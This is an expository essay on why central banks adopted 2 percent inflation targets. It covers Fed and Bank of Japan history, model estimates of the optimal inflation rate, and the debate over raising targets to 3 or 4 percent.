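Nobody asked for 2 percent before 2007, and Frederic Mishkin, a governor who called himself "a 2% kind of guy", made all but one of the requests before 2009. Only he chose 2 percent when Bernanke asked in March 2007. In January 2009, seven of the ten members who named a number wanted 2, though most of those seven had earlier preferred something lower. The most likely reason for the change is that interest rates had just hit the lower bound, which made a higher target look more useful. Shapiro and Wilson applied their method to the minutes of later meetings and estimated an implied target of 2.0 percent for 2012 to 2019.

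A change of index may explain why this seems to contradict the 1996 agreement. Around 2000 the committee switched from the consumer price index to the personal consumption expenditures index. Over the following years, the consumer price index ran 0.3 to 0.5 points higher than the new one. The 3 percent inflation that members discussed in 1996 looks like a consumer price index figure. If their 2 percent was too, it would equal 1.5 to 1.7 percent on the newer index, and Yellen's move from 2 percent in 1996 to 1.5 percent in 2007 may reflect only the change of index. If so, the public 2 percent target of 2012 was somewhat higher than the secret 2 percent target of 1996.

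People outside the Fed had long assumed that its target was closer to 2 percent. Inflation averaged about 1.8 percent from 2000 to 2007, and surveys put long-run expectations above 2 percent. William Poole of the St. Louis Fed reported in September 2006 that Wall Street economists thought the committee's real target range was 1.5 to 2.5 percent, not 1 to 2. Shapiro and Wilson conclude that expectations had become anchored well above the level the committee intended. They also acknowledge that members may have said 1.5 percent but acted as if they wanted higher inflation, perhaps because they valued growth.

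Bernanke's claim of continuity was accurate for the public, because the target matched the number people already assumed. But it was about half a point higher than most committee members had wanted five years earlier. New Zealand had done something similar in 2002, when it raised the midpoint of its target range to roughly the inflation rate people were used to.

### Japan adopts the norm

Inflation in Japan was too low. Consumer prices had fallen slowly for most of the period since the late 1990s, short-term interest rates were close to zero, and the Bank of Japan did not want to promise inflation it doubted it could produce.

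In 2006 the Bank of Japan's policy board published the range of inflation rates that its members considered price stability, which was about 0 to 2 percent, with most members near 1 percent. On 14 February 2012, three weeks after the Fed's announcement, the bank turned this into a goal. Inflation should be positive and no higher than 2 percent, so the number started as a ceiling in Japan too. For the time being, the bank would aim for 1 percent.

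That goal lasted eleven months. In the December 2012 election campaign, Shinzo Abe demanded a 2 percent target and suggested that he might change the law guaranteeing the bank's independence if he did not get it. He won easily, and on 22 January 2013 the bank announced the target in a joint statement with his government. Two of the nine board members voted against it.

The bank's official explanation was that the inflation rate consistent with price stability would rise as Japan's economy became more competitive and grew faster. The number therefore depended on reforms that the government would have to carry out. This was probably the strongest case that the governor, Masaaki Shirakawa, could make for it. Haruhiko Kuroda, who replaced him that spring, was much keener on the target. In a speech in March 2014 he gave three reasons for 2 percent: the price index overstated inflation, the bank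 needed room to cut interest rates in a recession, and 2 percent had become the global standard.

The first two are the usual arguments for a positive target, and they would have supported 1.5 or 3 percent about as well. Only the third supports 2 percent in particular. It has some economic basis, because exporters would have needed a steadily weaker yen if Japan had aimed higher than its trading partners, and could have tolerated a stronger one if it had aimed lower. None of the other central banks had chosen 2 percent with an economy like Japan's in mind, but by 2013 their choice was itself a reason for the next country to adopt it.

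### Thirteen years to reach it

The Bank of Japan aimed to reach 2 percent in about two years. In April 2013 Kuroda began buying government bonds on a scale meant to double the money the central bank had created. Excluding fresh food and the effect of a sales tax increase, inflation reached about 1.5 percent in the spring of 2014. It fell back to near zero within a year, after the higher tax hurt spending and oil prices collapsed. The bank bought more bonds, cut one of its interest rates below zero in 2016, and kept postponing the date for reaching 2 percent until 2018, when it stopped giving one.

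Its own review in September 2016 blamed the way Japanese people form their expectations, which depended heavily on the inflation they had recently experienced. A simple equation shows why this matters:

expected inflation = w × target + (1 − w) × recent inflation

The weight w measures how much people trust the target. If w is 1, a central bank can raise expected inflation from zero to 2 percent just by announcing the target. If w is a quarter and recent inflation is zero, the same announcement raises it to only 0.5 percent. Expectations then rise further only if actual inflation does, and inflation is hard to raise while people expect it to stay low.

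Japan's experience is in one way stronger evidence against relying on announced targets than it looks, because the Bank of Japan did far more than announce one. It also made some of the largest asset purchases any central bank had made, and for nearly a decade inflation still fell short of the target, though prices mostly stopped falling. A central bank that wants less inflation can always raise interest rates until people believe it, but one that wants more may find its rates already as low as they can go. Kohn had told the Fed's committee in 1989 that "credibility grows out of the barrel of an open market operation," meaning a central bank's purchases and sales of bonds, but in Japan even these operations produced little credibility.

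New Zealand's task in 1996 and 2002 was much easier than Japan's. Each time, New Zealand asked people to expect half a point more inflation, and its central bank had plainly been able to produce inflation that high. Japan asked people who had lived with roughly zero inflation for 15 years to expect 2 percent.

Japanese inflation finally rose largely because of pressures from abroad. From 2022, higher energy and food prices and a weak yen pushed it above 2 percent, where it stayed for more than three years. The Bank of Japan did not count this as success, because it wanted inflation that would last after import prices settled. On 30 October 2026 it reported that underlying inflation, which leaves out temporary factors, was "generally consistent" with the target, according to Jiji Press's *(Update 2) BOJ Says Inflation Generally Consistent with 2 Pct Target* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily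 check this claim because the bank itself decides which factors are temporary, much as New Zealand's central bank did in the 1990s.

The board voted 8 to 1 that day to keep its policy rate at 1.25 percent, the highest in 31 years. The dissenter, Hajime Takata, wanted 1.5 percent because he thought the bank had reached its target and should raise rates faster, according to News On Japan's *BOJ Says Underlying Inflation Has Effectively Reached 2% Target for First Time*. The long campaign has left the bank with a large holding of funds that invest in Japanese shares. The bank would have needed about 112 years to sell them at its old pace, and it has now shortened that to 43.

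Xinhua's *Japan's central bank keeps interest rate unchanged, says inflation target generally achieved* (2026) reports that the bank still listed crude oil, semiconductors and the weak yen among the external pressures pushing prices up, and that it raised its inflation forecast for fiscal year 2027 from 2.4 to 2.6 percent. Kazuo Ueda, the bank's governor, said policy would increasingly focus on keeping underlying inflation anchored around 2 percent, and suggested that interest rates might have to rise further to stop it going higher. The bank's report adds that it still has to examine how firmly inflation is anchored at that level.

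## What economic models say the best inflation rate is

Economists calculated most of their estimates of the best inflation rate after central banks had begun using 2 percent. Adam and Weber reviewed 60 years of this research and found only negative best rates in papers from 1960 to the mid-1990s. So when New Zealand chose its range in 1988, the research favored falling prices. Newer models then raised the usual estimate to zero, and positive rates became common only after 2010.

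In this research, the best inflation rate is the one that makes the typical household in a model best off, counting both what it consumes and how much it works. An economist writes equations for households, firms and the central bank, solves them for different inflation rates and compares the results. The answer depends on which costs and benefits of inflation the equations include.

### Cash and Friedman's rule

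Milton Friedman's argument of 1969 starts from cash. A household that keeps $1,000 in banknotes when bonds pay 5 percent gives up $50 a year in interest, so it takes trouble to hold less. It goes to the bank more often, or pays its bills late. This effort is a waste, because the government can print banknotes for almost nothing, and people would stop bothering if bonds paid no interest either. Since the nominal interest rate is the real rate plus expected inflation, a nominal rate of zero requires:

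inflation = −(real interest rate)

If the real rate is between 2 and 4 percent, prices should fall by 2 to 4 percent a year.

Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (2010), in *The Optimal Rate of Inflation*, looked for reasons to depart from this rule that could justify the targets used around the world. One is that inflation taxes people who hold money, including those whose income escapes ordinary taxes, but more than 30 percent of income would have to go untaxed before 2 percent became the best rate. A better reason is that foreigners hold most American banknotes, so inflation transfers some of their value to the United States. On this argument alone, the best American rate would be between 2 and 10 percent. But the argument doesn't explain why Canada, Australia and New Zealand have similar targets, since hardly anyone abroad uses their banknotes.

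Friedman's rule matters less than it used to. The economist John Cochrane concedes on his blog that most money now sits in accounts that can pay interest, although he says his own pays almost none. The real interest rate has also fallen. Adam and Weber note that it may have dropped below zero, in which case the rule implies positive inflation.

### Sticky prices

From the mid-1990s, most researchers used New Keynesian models, in which firms change their prices only occasionally, so inflation distorts relative prices. If the average price level is constant, firms have less need to change their prices and the distortion disappears. The best inflation rate is therefore zero in models where sticky prices are the only reason inflation matters.

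Many of these models use a shortcut devised by the economist Guillermo Calvo. In each quarter, every firm has the same probability, α, of being unable to change its price, however wrong the price has become. On average:

life of a price = 1/(1 − α) quarters

With α at 0.8, a price lasts five quarters. Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe combined cash with prices this sticky and got a best rate of −0.57 percent, much closer to zero than to the −2.91 percent that Friedman's rule gave in the same model. But the best rate is sensitive to α. It is −2.9 percent with α at 0.5 and −0.3 percent with α at 0.85, and estimates of α from data on the whole economy cover that entire range. The best rate stays near zero across the range only if the government relies on income taxes and sets them together with inflation, because it can then use revenue from creating money to tax people less.

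Calvo's shortcut probably exaggerates the harm from inflation, since a few unlucky firms go for years without changing their prices. In menu-cost models, a firm can change its price whenever it pays a small fee, so firms correct the worst prices first. This makes both inflation and deflation less harmful. According to Adam and Weber, the best inflation rate in some menu-cost models is therefore clearly negative again.

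Their own research gives a reason for positive inflation. In most categories of consumer spending, a product gets cheaper over its life relative to newer rivals, as last year's television does when this year's model arrives. If the seller rarely changes the product's price, a general rise in prices still makes it cheaper relative to those rivals.

New Zealand originally added a point to its target because its price index overstated inflation. Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe's result on measurement bias casts doubt on that reasoning. Suppose phones improve every year and shops keep the label price at $500. If the label price is the one firms find hard to change, the best policy keeps label prices constant. An index that ignores quality will then show zero inflation, so the target needs no allowance. An allowance is right only if firms find the quality-adjusted price harder to change, and nobody had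 established which was the case. Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe also assumed that all products improve at once. If improvements instead arrive with new products, as Adam and Weber assume, some measured inflation is best.

### The lower bound

The most common argument for a positive target is that it gives a central bank more room to cut interest rates. Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe tested this argument in a larger model fitted to the postwar American economy, with sticky wages as well as sticky prices. In that model, the best inflation rate was −0.4 percent. The policy rate averaged 4.4 percent with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, so reaching zero would take a fall of more than four standard deviations. They called the chance of this "practically nil". But the Federal Reserve's rate had already been near zero for a year and a half when their paper came out in June 2010.

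Their claim applied only to a central bank following the best possible policy. They also assumed a real interest rate of 4.8 percent, but when they lowered it by 2 points, the policy rate was still almost three standard deviations above zero. A more important reason the rate stayed so far above zero is probably that their model included shocks to productivity and government spending but none from the financial system.

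In *The Optimal Inflation Rate in New Keynesian Models*, Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Wieland (2012) included shocks that sometimes make investors demand a higher return relative to the central bank's rate. Spending then falls, and the bank may be unable to cut its rate any further. They set the size and persistence of these shocks so that the economy reached the lower bound on interest rates about as often as the United States had since the Second World War.

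In this model, inflation does harm in three ways. It distorts relative prices. It makes any further swing in inflation more harmful, because prices are already out of line. It also makes inflation itself more volatile, since firms that know their prices will lose value react more strongly when they get the chance to change them. Its benefit is that interest rates reach the lower bound less often.

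Coibion and colleagues found that the best rate was 1.5 percent, or 1.9 percent when they allowed for uncertainty about the model's numbers. The rate is low because episodes at the lower bound are rare, though each is very damaging. With inflation at 2 percent, a two-year episode causes losses that add up to 6.2 percent of consumption, beyond those of a usual recession. Such an episode happens about once in 20 years, so the loss spread over those 80 quarters is about 0.08 percent of consumption. A higher target could save at most that much, while higher inflation causes losses in every quarter.

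This reasoning depends on how rare the episodes are. Coibion and colleagues found that the best rate rises to 3 percent if the episodes occur three times as often. In their 2010 draft, they took the historical frequency to be about two years in 60. People then expected American interest rates to stay near zero until at least the end of 2010, but the Fed did not raise its rate until December 2015.

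In 2016 the three economists returned to the question with Marc Dordal i Carreras, using the experience of several countries. According to an extract in Equitable Growth's *Rethinking Inflation Targets for Long ZLB Episodes*, leaving out Japan lowers the estimated share of time at the lower bound to 6 percent and the length of an episode to just under three years, which brings the best inflation rate down to 2 percent.

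Andrade, Galí and colleagues studied how the best target changes when the real interest rate falls permanently in *The Optimal Inflation Target and the Natural Rate of Interest* (2019). They used American data from the Great Moderation, the calm decades before the 2008 financial crisis, to estimate a model with sticky prices, sticky wages and a lower bound on interest rates. The model's central bank sets rates much as the Fed did in that period and keeps them low for a while after a crisis, which partly stands in for the bond purchases and promises about future rates that real central banks have used.

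Andrade and colleagues estimated that the real interest rate was 2.5 percent in the years before the crisis. At that rate, the best inflation target in their model was about 2 percent, and the economy had roughly a 6 percent chance of being at the lower bound on interest rates. If the real rate fell by 1 percentage point and the target didn't change, that chance nearly doubled. The best response was to raise the target by 0.99 points, which limited the increase in that chance to half a percentage point. When they allowed for uncertainty about the economy, the best target rose to 2.4 percent, because aiming too low does more damage than aiming too high by the same amount.

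### A worked example

Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. A central bank's room to cut interest rates is roughly the neutral real interest rate plus the inflation target, if people expect inflation to match the target.

| Neutral real rate | Inflation target | Room to cut |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 percent | 2 percent | 4.5 points |
| 1.5 percent | 2 percent | 3.5 points |
| 1.5 percent | 3 percent | 4.5 points |
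| 0.5 percent | 2 percent | 2.5 points |
| 0.5 percent | 4 percent | 4.5 points |

According to Coibion and colleagues' draft, the Fed cut its rate by 4.76 percentage points in the average recession from 1958 until the one that began in 2007. A country with room to cut by 4.5 points could therefore respond almost fully to an average recession. With room for only 2.5 points, it would fall short in most recessions, since the Fed cut by more than that in six of the eight before 2007.

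The table accounts only for room to cut interest rates, so its target rises by exactly as much as the real rate falls. Andrade and colleagues also count the harm that higher inflation does each year, and they still find that the target should rise by nearly as much as the real rate falls, because episodes at the lower bound become much more frequent. But they report this for real rates near 2.5 percent. In general they find that the best target rises by less than the real rate falls, so their result does not establish that a country with a neutral rate of 0.5 percent should aim for 4 percent inflation.

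Price-level targeting could also provide some of the missing help. Under this policy, a central bank makes up for past misses, so after a year of 1 percent inflation it aims for extra inflation until prices are back on their old path. People in a slump then expect higher inflation later, which lowers the real interest rate. In both Andrade's model and Coibion's, price-level targeting makes the best inflation rate much lower. But it works only if people understand and believe the central bank's promise. A Boston Fed summary of *The Optimal Inflation Target and the Natural Rate of Interest* warns that they might take a promise of low interest rates as a sign that the slump will last.

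### Wages that resist cuts

The results for downward wage rigidity vary most. The usual argument is that inflation lets real wages fall without a pay cut. Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe looked at the few models that had tried to measure this effect and found best inflation rates below 0.5 percent. Later models that put a floor under wage growth often give 2 percent or more, even when they don't include a lower bound on interest rates.

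In Coibion and colleagues' model, wage rigidity lowers the best inflation rate. When wages cannot fall in a recession, firms' costs fall less, so inflation drops less and the central bank does not need to cut interest rates as far. Interest rates then reach their lower bound less often, which reduces the need for extra inflation. However, the model's wage floor applies to the average wage, so it leaves out the case where the original argument is strongest, that of one struggling firm in a healthy economy.

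Cochrane thinks that moving from 2 percent inflation to zero would force fewer pay cuts than one might expect, though he offers no estimate. Most people's pay grows as they gain experience and the economy becomes more productive, so many would still get a rise if inflation averaged zero. People also change jobs often, and many already take pay cuts.

### What the studies add up to

Opatrny, Opatrny and colleagues published *Optimal Inflation Rate* in June 2026. They believe it is the first meta-analysis (a statistical study of other studies' results) of this research. They collected 777 estimates from 116 studies published between 1989 and 2026. They used language models to extract the numbers and record how each economic model worked, after tuning the instructions on seven studies coded by hand and checking the output for 31 papers.

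The average best inflation rate is 0.61 percent across the single estimates that each study's authors preferred, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.97. The average across all 777 estimates is 0.59 percent when each study gets equal weight.

Hardly any model economy has a best rate near this average. The median of the preferred estimates is almost exactly zero, and the full set clusters near zero and around 2 percent. The average also depends on what counts as an estimate. Opatrny and colleagues left out seven early papers that derived Friedman's rule as a general proposition without calculating a number from data. A widely used catalogue of the literature lists each at −4 percent. Including them at that rate would lower the average to about 0.35 percent.

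Researchers might have adjusted their models until they justified the target that central banks already had. Opatrny and colleagues tested for this by counting the estimates just above and just below 2 percent. If researchers preferred results that reached the target, more than half of these estimates should be above it. Of the 107 estimates within half a percentage point of the target, only 36 percent were. This is good evidence that researchers did not adjust their results to get above 2 percent, but weaker evidence that the target had no influence, because the test could miss researchers who were satisfied with a result slightly below it.

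Authors at central banks were about as likely as those at universities to report a best inflation rate between 1.5 and 2.5 percent. Among studies with similar models, the central bank authors' estimates were 0.7 percentage points lower, which does not suggest that they were defending their employers' targets.

The estimates differ mainly because the models do. Opatrny and colleagues ran a very large number of regressions with different combinations of features and gave more weight to the combinations that explained the estimates best. These features had some of the largest effects:

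| Feature of the model | Effect on the best rate |
|---|---|
| No active monetary policy | +4.0 points |
| Changing wages is costly, and large changes especially so | +2.0 points |
| Shocks that raise firms' costs | +1.7 points |
| No cash in the economy | +1.5 points |
| Wages that resist cuts | +1.4 points |
| Shocks to productivity only | −1.3 points |
| Shoppers must hold cash before they buy | −1.5 points |
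| The central bank follows Friedman's rule | −3.3 points |
| Prices stay fixed for a set number of periods | −3.6 points |

Some of these effects reveal little about economies. A model in which the central bank follows Friedman's rule produces deflation by construction. The largest negative effect, for models that fix prices for a set period, comes from about 1 percent of the estimates. When Coibion and colleagues changed only that feature of their model, fixing prices for three quarters, the best rate instead rose from 1.5 to 2.2 percent. The regressions compare studies that differ in many ways at once, so they cannot isolate a single assumption as well as one research team can by changing it and rerunning the model.

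Opatrny and colleagues used the regressions to predict the best rate for several kinds of economy. The predicted rate is 0.7 percent for an economy with sticky prices and flexible wages, where people value holding money, and 1.5 percent for one without cash. For a sticky-price economy where wages resist cuts, it is 2.3 percent, with or without a lower bound. They conclude that the 2 percent target depends on wage rigidity and the lower bound together, but in their figures wage rigidity alone is enough. Whether a model has a lower bound also does not reliably predict its result. These predictions are rough, since only 41 estimates come from models with wages that resist cuts, and 26 from models that also have a lower bound.

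About 85 percent of the estimates that name a country are for the United States. Only one study fits its model to a formerly communist country, and none to Latin America or another emerging market. Only 16 estimates, from three papers, have a true standard error, so the usual tests for publication bias are of little use. Opatrny and colleagues also give Coibion and colleagues' results as 1.1 and 1.4 percent, which are the figures in the 2010 draft. Coibion and colleagues later raised them to 1.5 and 1.9 percent, though one such error would barely change the average.

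Measurement bias is a bigger problem, because it is unclear whether inflation in these models refers to the official index or to the true cost of living. Opatrny and colleagues cite estimates that the American index overstates inflation by 0.8 to 1.1 points a year, and others that its treatment of housing offsets about a quarter of a point of that. If the bias is 1 point and 0.6 percent is the true rate, the matching target for the official index is 1.6 percent, not far from 2. If 0.6 percent refers to the official index, the true best rate is slightly below zero. Opatrny and colleagues decline to choose between these readings.

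The models do not single out 2 percent, and on average they do not support a higher rate either. An economist can defend a target of 2 or 3 percent with respectable models, particularly ones that assume a low real interest rate or wages that are hard to cut, but more models support zero.

### What the models leave out

Cochrane made his comments in a 2017 post about a survey of this literature by Anthony Diercks, an economist at the Federal Reserve. Diercks hoped to help the public understand why the target was 2 percent. Cochrane thought the survey instead showed that central banks had "pulled 2% out of a hat", but he did not want them to change the target. He argued that a good academic paper studies one mechanism closely, while policymakers have to weigh 150 of them. He also thought that a target is useful mainly because it does not change, so 0, 2 or 4 percent would probably work about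 equally well.

The researchers acknowledge many omissions. Coibion and colleagues leave out bond purchases and extra government spending during a crisis, which would make the lower bound less harmful and reduce the best inflation rate. They also leave out involuntary unemployment and the way recessions hit poorer households hardest, which could raise the best rate. As a rough check, they gave swings in output more than ten times the weight of swings in inflation, and the best rate stayed below 2.5 percent.

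For a country that already has a target, the more serious omission is the difficulty of changing the inflation rate people expect. The models generally compare economies that have already settled at different inflation rates, and in 98 percent of the estimates in the meta-analysis, people understand how the economy works and form their expectations accordingly. The Bank of Japan spent more than a decade after 2013 trying to persuade people to expect higher inflation.

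Cochrane's argument for keeping the current target would apply to any target a country already had. It is also hard to reconcile with the lower bound, since a 4 percent target gives a central bank 4 more percentage points to cut from interest rates than a zero target does. He accepts that a central bank may change its target for a very good reason, and Andrade and colleagues suggest one. According to the Boston Fed's summary, they argue that the real interest rate was among the main considerations when central banks chose 2 percent, so a lower real rate should prompt central banks to reconsider. That account fits the Federal Reserve's choice better than New Zealand's, since New Zealand's interest rates were far above the lower bound in 1988.

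## 2010 to 2021: the case for a higher target and the cost of changing it

By the spring of 2009 the American and British central banks had cut their interest rates almost to zero, and both economies were still shrinking. Over the following decade several prominent economists argued that central banks should aim for 3 or 4 percent inflation, so that they would have more room to cut rates in the next downturn. No large rich country raised its target above 2 percent.

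### A question about 4 percent

*Rethinking Macroeconomic Policy* (Blanchard, Dell’Ariccia and Mauro, 2010) cites estimates that the Federal Reserve would have cut its rate by another 3 to 5 percentage points if it could have. The estimates come from a simple Taylor rule, a formula that sets the interest rate based on inflation and the state of the economy. With higher inflation before the crisis, interest rates would have started higher, and governments would not have had to borrow so much to support spending.

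All three economists worked at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where Blanchard was chief economist, so their paper attracted a lot of attention. They only asked whether the net costs of inflation are "much higher at, say, 4 percent than at 2 percent", though people often remember the paper as a proposal for a 4 percent target. They had replies to most of the costs. Inflation is a tax on holding money, but other taxes also distort behaviour. Governments could stop taxing the part of interest that only makes up for rising prices, and investors could buy bonds whose payments rise with the price index. Blanchard and his colleagues were more worried that employers and unions would link wages to inflation automatically. A jump in the oil price would then raise wages, and through them other prices.

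Bernanke (2010) rejected the idea six months later in *The Economic Outlook and Monetary Policy*, delivered at the annual central bankers' conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. In the passage that ForexLive (2010) reproduced, he accepted that a period of higher inflation could help a country coming out of a long deflation. But for the United States he expected "much greater costs than benefits", because inflation would be higher and probably more volatile, and the Fed would waste credibility it had worked hard to earn.

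Ball (2014), in *The Case for a Long-Run Inflation Target of Four Percent*, argued that recessions would be milder with a 4 percent target, and that 4 percent inflation does an economy no significant harm.

### How often would rates hit the floor?

The strength of this case depends on how often interest rates would reach their lower bound. In *Monetary Policy in a Low Interest Rate World*, Kiley and Roberts (2017), two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, began with a simple calculation. From 1960 to 2007 the Fed's policy rate averaged about 6 percent, with a standard deviation of 3.25 percentage points. If rates followed a bell curve with those values, they would fall below zero less than 5 percent of the time. If the average were 3 percent, as a neutral real rate of 1 percent and a 2 percent inflation target imply, they would fall below zero 18 percent of the time.

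The bell curve leaves out a feedback. When a central bank cannot cut any further, spending and inflation fall more than they otherwise would, and this keeps the rate at zero for longer. Kiley and Roberts included it by running simulations in the Fed's main economic model, with a central bank that followed a simple Taylor rule and aimed for 2 percent:

| Normal policy rate | Time at the lower bound | Average inflation | Average output relative to capacity |
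|---|---|---|---|
| 6 percent | 5 percent | 2.0 percent | −0.1 percent |
| 5 percent | 10 percent | 1.9 percent | −0.1 percent |
| 4 percent | 20 percent | 1.7 percent | −0.4 percent |
| 3 percent | 38 percent | 1.2 percent | −1.1 percent |

In the bottom row, the average episode at zero lasts almost two and a half years. In a smaller academic model, the share of time spent at zero was similar, at 33 percent, but inflation averaged only 0.1 percent.

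Ball checked the conclusion in a published comment on the paper, using algebra that fits on a postcard. He combined the same Taylor rule with an equation in which inflation falls by a quarter of a point when output falls by 1 percent. With a neutral real rate of 1 percent and a 2 percent target, this gives:

interest rate = 3 + 1.375 × (output relative to capacity, in percent)

The interest rate reaches zero when output is 2.2 percent below capacity, which normally means unemployment about 1.1 points above its usual level. Seven of the eight American recessions since 1960 were worse than that. With a 4 percent target, the equation starts from 5 instead of 3, and the rate reaches zero when output is 3.6 percent below capacity. A higher target would help in mild and moderate recessions, but a deep one would still push the rate to zero.

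These results are much worse than earlier ones, mainly because earlier researchers had assumed that the central bank would do more to help after a slump. In a 2009 study, rates were at the floor 16 percent of the time. When Kiley and Roberts removed that study's assumption that the bank gives extra help after a severe slump, the share rose to 26 percent. When they also let the floor bind for up to 15 years instead of 4, it rose to 40 percent. Coibion and colleagues, whose best inflation rate was only 1.5 percent, had made a similar assumption. In their model, the central bank keeps track of the rate cuts it could not make and makes up for some of them later by holding rates down.

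In Kiley and Roberts's simulations with the simple rule and a neutral real rate of 1 percent, the best inflation targets ranged from about 2 to 4 percent. The best target depended on the model, the weight given to output, and whether the best inflation rate would have been zero or 2 percent without a lower bound on interest rates. Kiley and Roberts assumed the costs of steady inflation rather than calculating them, so their work is better evidence about the benefits of a higher target than about where to set it.

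Ball thought their range was too low. They had assumed that an economy's normal level of output is also its best level, but he assumed that the best level is 5 percent higher, because taxes and weak competition hold output down. Losses in these calculations grow with the square of the shortfall, so losing another 1 percent of output adds 1 unit of loss if the economy starts at its best level, but 11 units (36 minus 25) if it starts 5 percent below. In one version of the Fed's model, this change alone raised the best target from 3 percent to 4. Ball admitted that there is "little hard evidence" for the 5 percent figure.

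### A promise instead of a higher number

Kiley and Roberts also tested a central bank that fully makes up for the interest rate cuts it could not make. In the Fed's model, rates are still at the lower bound 22 percent of the time, but inflation averages 2 percent and output is only 0.1 percent below capacity. Under this policy, the case for a higher target "effectively disappears". Like price-level targeting, though, the policy depends on people believing the central bank's promise during the slump.

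Ball worked out what the promise would have required after the 2008 crisis, generously assuming that it would have halved the damage. The Fed would still have had to hold its rate at zero from 2017 to 2023, while unemployment fell to 2.1 percent and inflation rose to 3.5 percent. He doubted that the Fed would do this or that anybody would expect it to. The objection is strong because the promise helps only if people believe it during the slump, and once the slump is over the central bank has good reason to raise rates earlier than it promised.

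Bernanke, who had left the Fed by then, also commented on the paper and doubted its starting point. If rates would be at zero a third of the time under ordinary policies, inflation should average well below 2 percent. Yet financial markets and professional forecasters expected about 2 percent far into the future. He concluded that they expected the Fed, perhaps with help from government spending, to use other tools such as bond purchases, which the simulations left out. Forecasters may also write down 2 percent because it is the target, but investors with money at stake have less reason to.

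Another option in the paper was to keep the 2 percent target but aim for nearly 3 percent whenever interest rates were above the floor, so that inflation would average 2 percent across good and bad years. The Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman said in the discussion that this was a higher target under another name. He understood why somebody might prefer it, but he thought the Fed had limited its own choices by treating 2 percent as permanent merely because it had announced it.

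In June 2017, a group of 22 economists asked the Fed to reconsider its 2 percent inflation target. In a letter published as the Center for Popular Democracy's *Prominent Economists Question Fed Inflation Target* (2017), they argued that the neutral rate had fallen, so the right target was higher than it had been ten years earlier. The signatories included Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate, and Narayana Kocherlakota, a former president of the Minneapolis Fed. They proposed a commission to study the question and did not name a new target. They also complained that some Fed policymakers treated 2 percent as a ceiling, although the Fed's statement expressed equal concern about inflation above and below it.

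### What a change would cost

Many economists who accepted the argument for a higher target still opposed raising it. Money and Banking's *Is 2% Still the Solution?* says that policymakers starting from scratch might well choose a higher target, but that they would probably lose a lot of credibility by switching now. Opponents worry about several different harms, some more serious than others.

**Raising the target once may lead investors to suspect it will be raised again.** If a central bank moves its target from 2 to 4 percent because recessions have become harder to fight, investors may wonder whether it will move to 6 percent after the next bad recession. Long-run inflation expectations could then settle above 4 percent, or not settle at all. The usual reply is that the bank can announce a single change years in advance and explain the reason for it. *What Should the Inflation Target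 Be?* (Ambrocio, Ferrero and colleagues, 2022) mentions a more flexible version, in which the bank publishes the dates of future reviews and links any change to estimates of the neutral real rate.

The two replies conflict, because regular reviews lead people to expect that the number may change again. The neutral rate is also a poor basis for a rule. When Ambrocio and colleagues asked economists for its current value, the answers ranged from −3.2 to 5 percent. Still, Canada has reviewed its target about every five years without unsettling expectations, although it has always kept 2 percent. New Zealand raised its midpoint twice, by half a percentage point each time, and long-run expectations stayed within the target range. The fear of unsettling expectations therefore looks exaggerated for small, well-explained changes, but nobody has tested it on a change of 2 percentage points.

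**Lenders would lose.** Suppose a saver buys a ten-year bond with a fixed payment, expecting 2 percent inflation, and the target rises to 4 percent the next day. If the central bank meets the new target, the final payment buys about 18 percent less than she expected. The borrower gains what she loses, so the country as a whole is no poorer, but she may reasonably feel cheated. If the central bank gives five years' notice, her loss falls to about 9 percent, and anyone whose bond matures within the five years loses nothing. Notice helps holders of 30-year bonds much less, and they cannot avoid the loss by selling, because the price of their bonds drops on the day of the announcement.

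Governments are among the largest borrowers, which makes their motive for raising an inflation target look suspicious. Ambrocio and colleagues found that economists in countries with more public debt were somewhat more likely to want a higher target, and suggest that some respondents may have wanted inflation to shrink the debt. A government that raised its target while deeply in debt would have trouble persuading bondholders that its only reason was the lower bound on interest rates.

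**Inflation would be higher every year.** Bernanke raised this objection to a higher target in 2017, and preferred policies that raise inflation only after a slump. Economists dispute how much harm the extra inflation would do each year. Kiley and Roberts cite research finding that American inflation in the 1970s and early 1980s distorted relative prices less than standard models predict. Taxes are a clearer problem. A saver who earns a real return of 3 percent before tax, and pays 30 percent tax on her interest, keeps a real return of 1.5 percent when inflation is 2 percent and only 0.9 percent when it is 4. Blanchard and colleagues are right that governments could fix this, but a central bank cannot, and it would have to raise its target without knowing whether the legislature would change the tax rules.

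The extra room to cut rates may also be smaller than it looks. Ambrocio and colleagues point to research by L'Huillier and Schoenle, who argue that firms change their prices more often when the target is higher. Interest rate cuts then have less effect on output, so raising the target by 2 points adds less than 2 points of useful room. A target of 4 percent is also about the rate at which Americans start paying attention to inflation, according to the estimate mentioned earlier.

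**The country's target would differ from its trading partners' targets.** If one country aims for 4 percent inflation and its trading partners aim for 2, its currency should lose about 2 percent a year against theirs, which keeps its exporters roughly as competitive as before. This is a nuisance for firms that sign long contracts abroad, but countries with floating currencies can tolerate it. Australia has aimed half a point above the common 2 percent target since 1993, and India targets 4 percent.

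The harder part is probably explaining the change. A finance minister who keeps 2 percent can point to other countries, as the Bank of Japan's governor did in 2014, while one who chooses 4 has to defend the number alone. Countries could avoid this by changing their targets together, but they would all have to agree on the new number at the same time.

**A central bank that misses a 2 percent inflation target may also miss a 4 percent one.** Japan is the obvious cautionary example. A target that nobody believes gives the bank no extra room to cut interest rates, and missing a second target may damage its reputation further. This makes a higher target hard to establish when the bank most needs it. The bank could instead wait until inflation is already near or above 2 percent and interest rates are well above their floor, when it can clearly produce more inflation. But people may then see the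 higher target as giving up on the old one.

Money and Banking's *The Case for a Higher Inflation Target Gets Stronger* adds a political risk, which is that the next government might reverse a new target if it lacked lasting public support. Its writers thought new research had strengthened the case for 3 percent, but they were reluctant to endorse a higher number because central banks had worked so hard to make people believe in 2 percent.

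### Asking 613 economists

Ambrocio and colleagues came closest to measuring how much of the support for 2 percent is support for not changing the target. In December 2020 and January 2021 they sent an anonymous survey to about 6,000 economists. Most were in the top 10 percent of authors in RePEc, a large database of economics research, and the rest belonged to two research networks. The survey received 613 replies, including 241 from the United States and 159 from the euro area.

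About four in five respondents wanted their central bank to have an explicit inflation target. Of those who named a number, 54 percent chose their country's current target, 30 percent a higher one and 16 percent a lower one. Those who wanted a higher or lower target typically wanted to move it by 1 percentage point.

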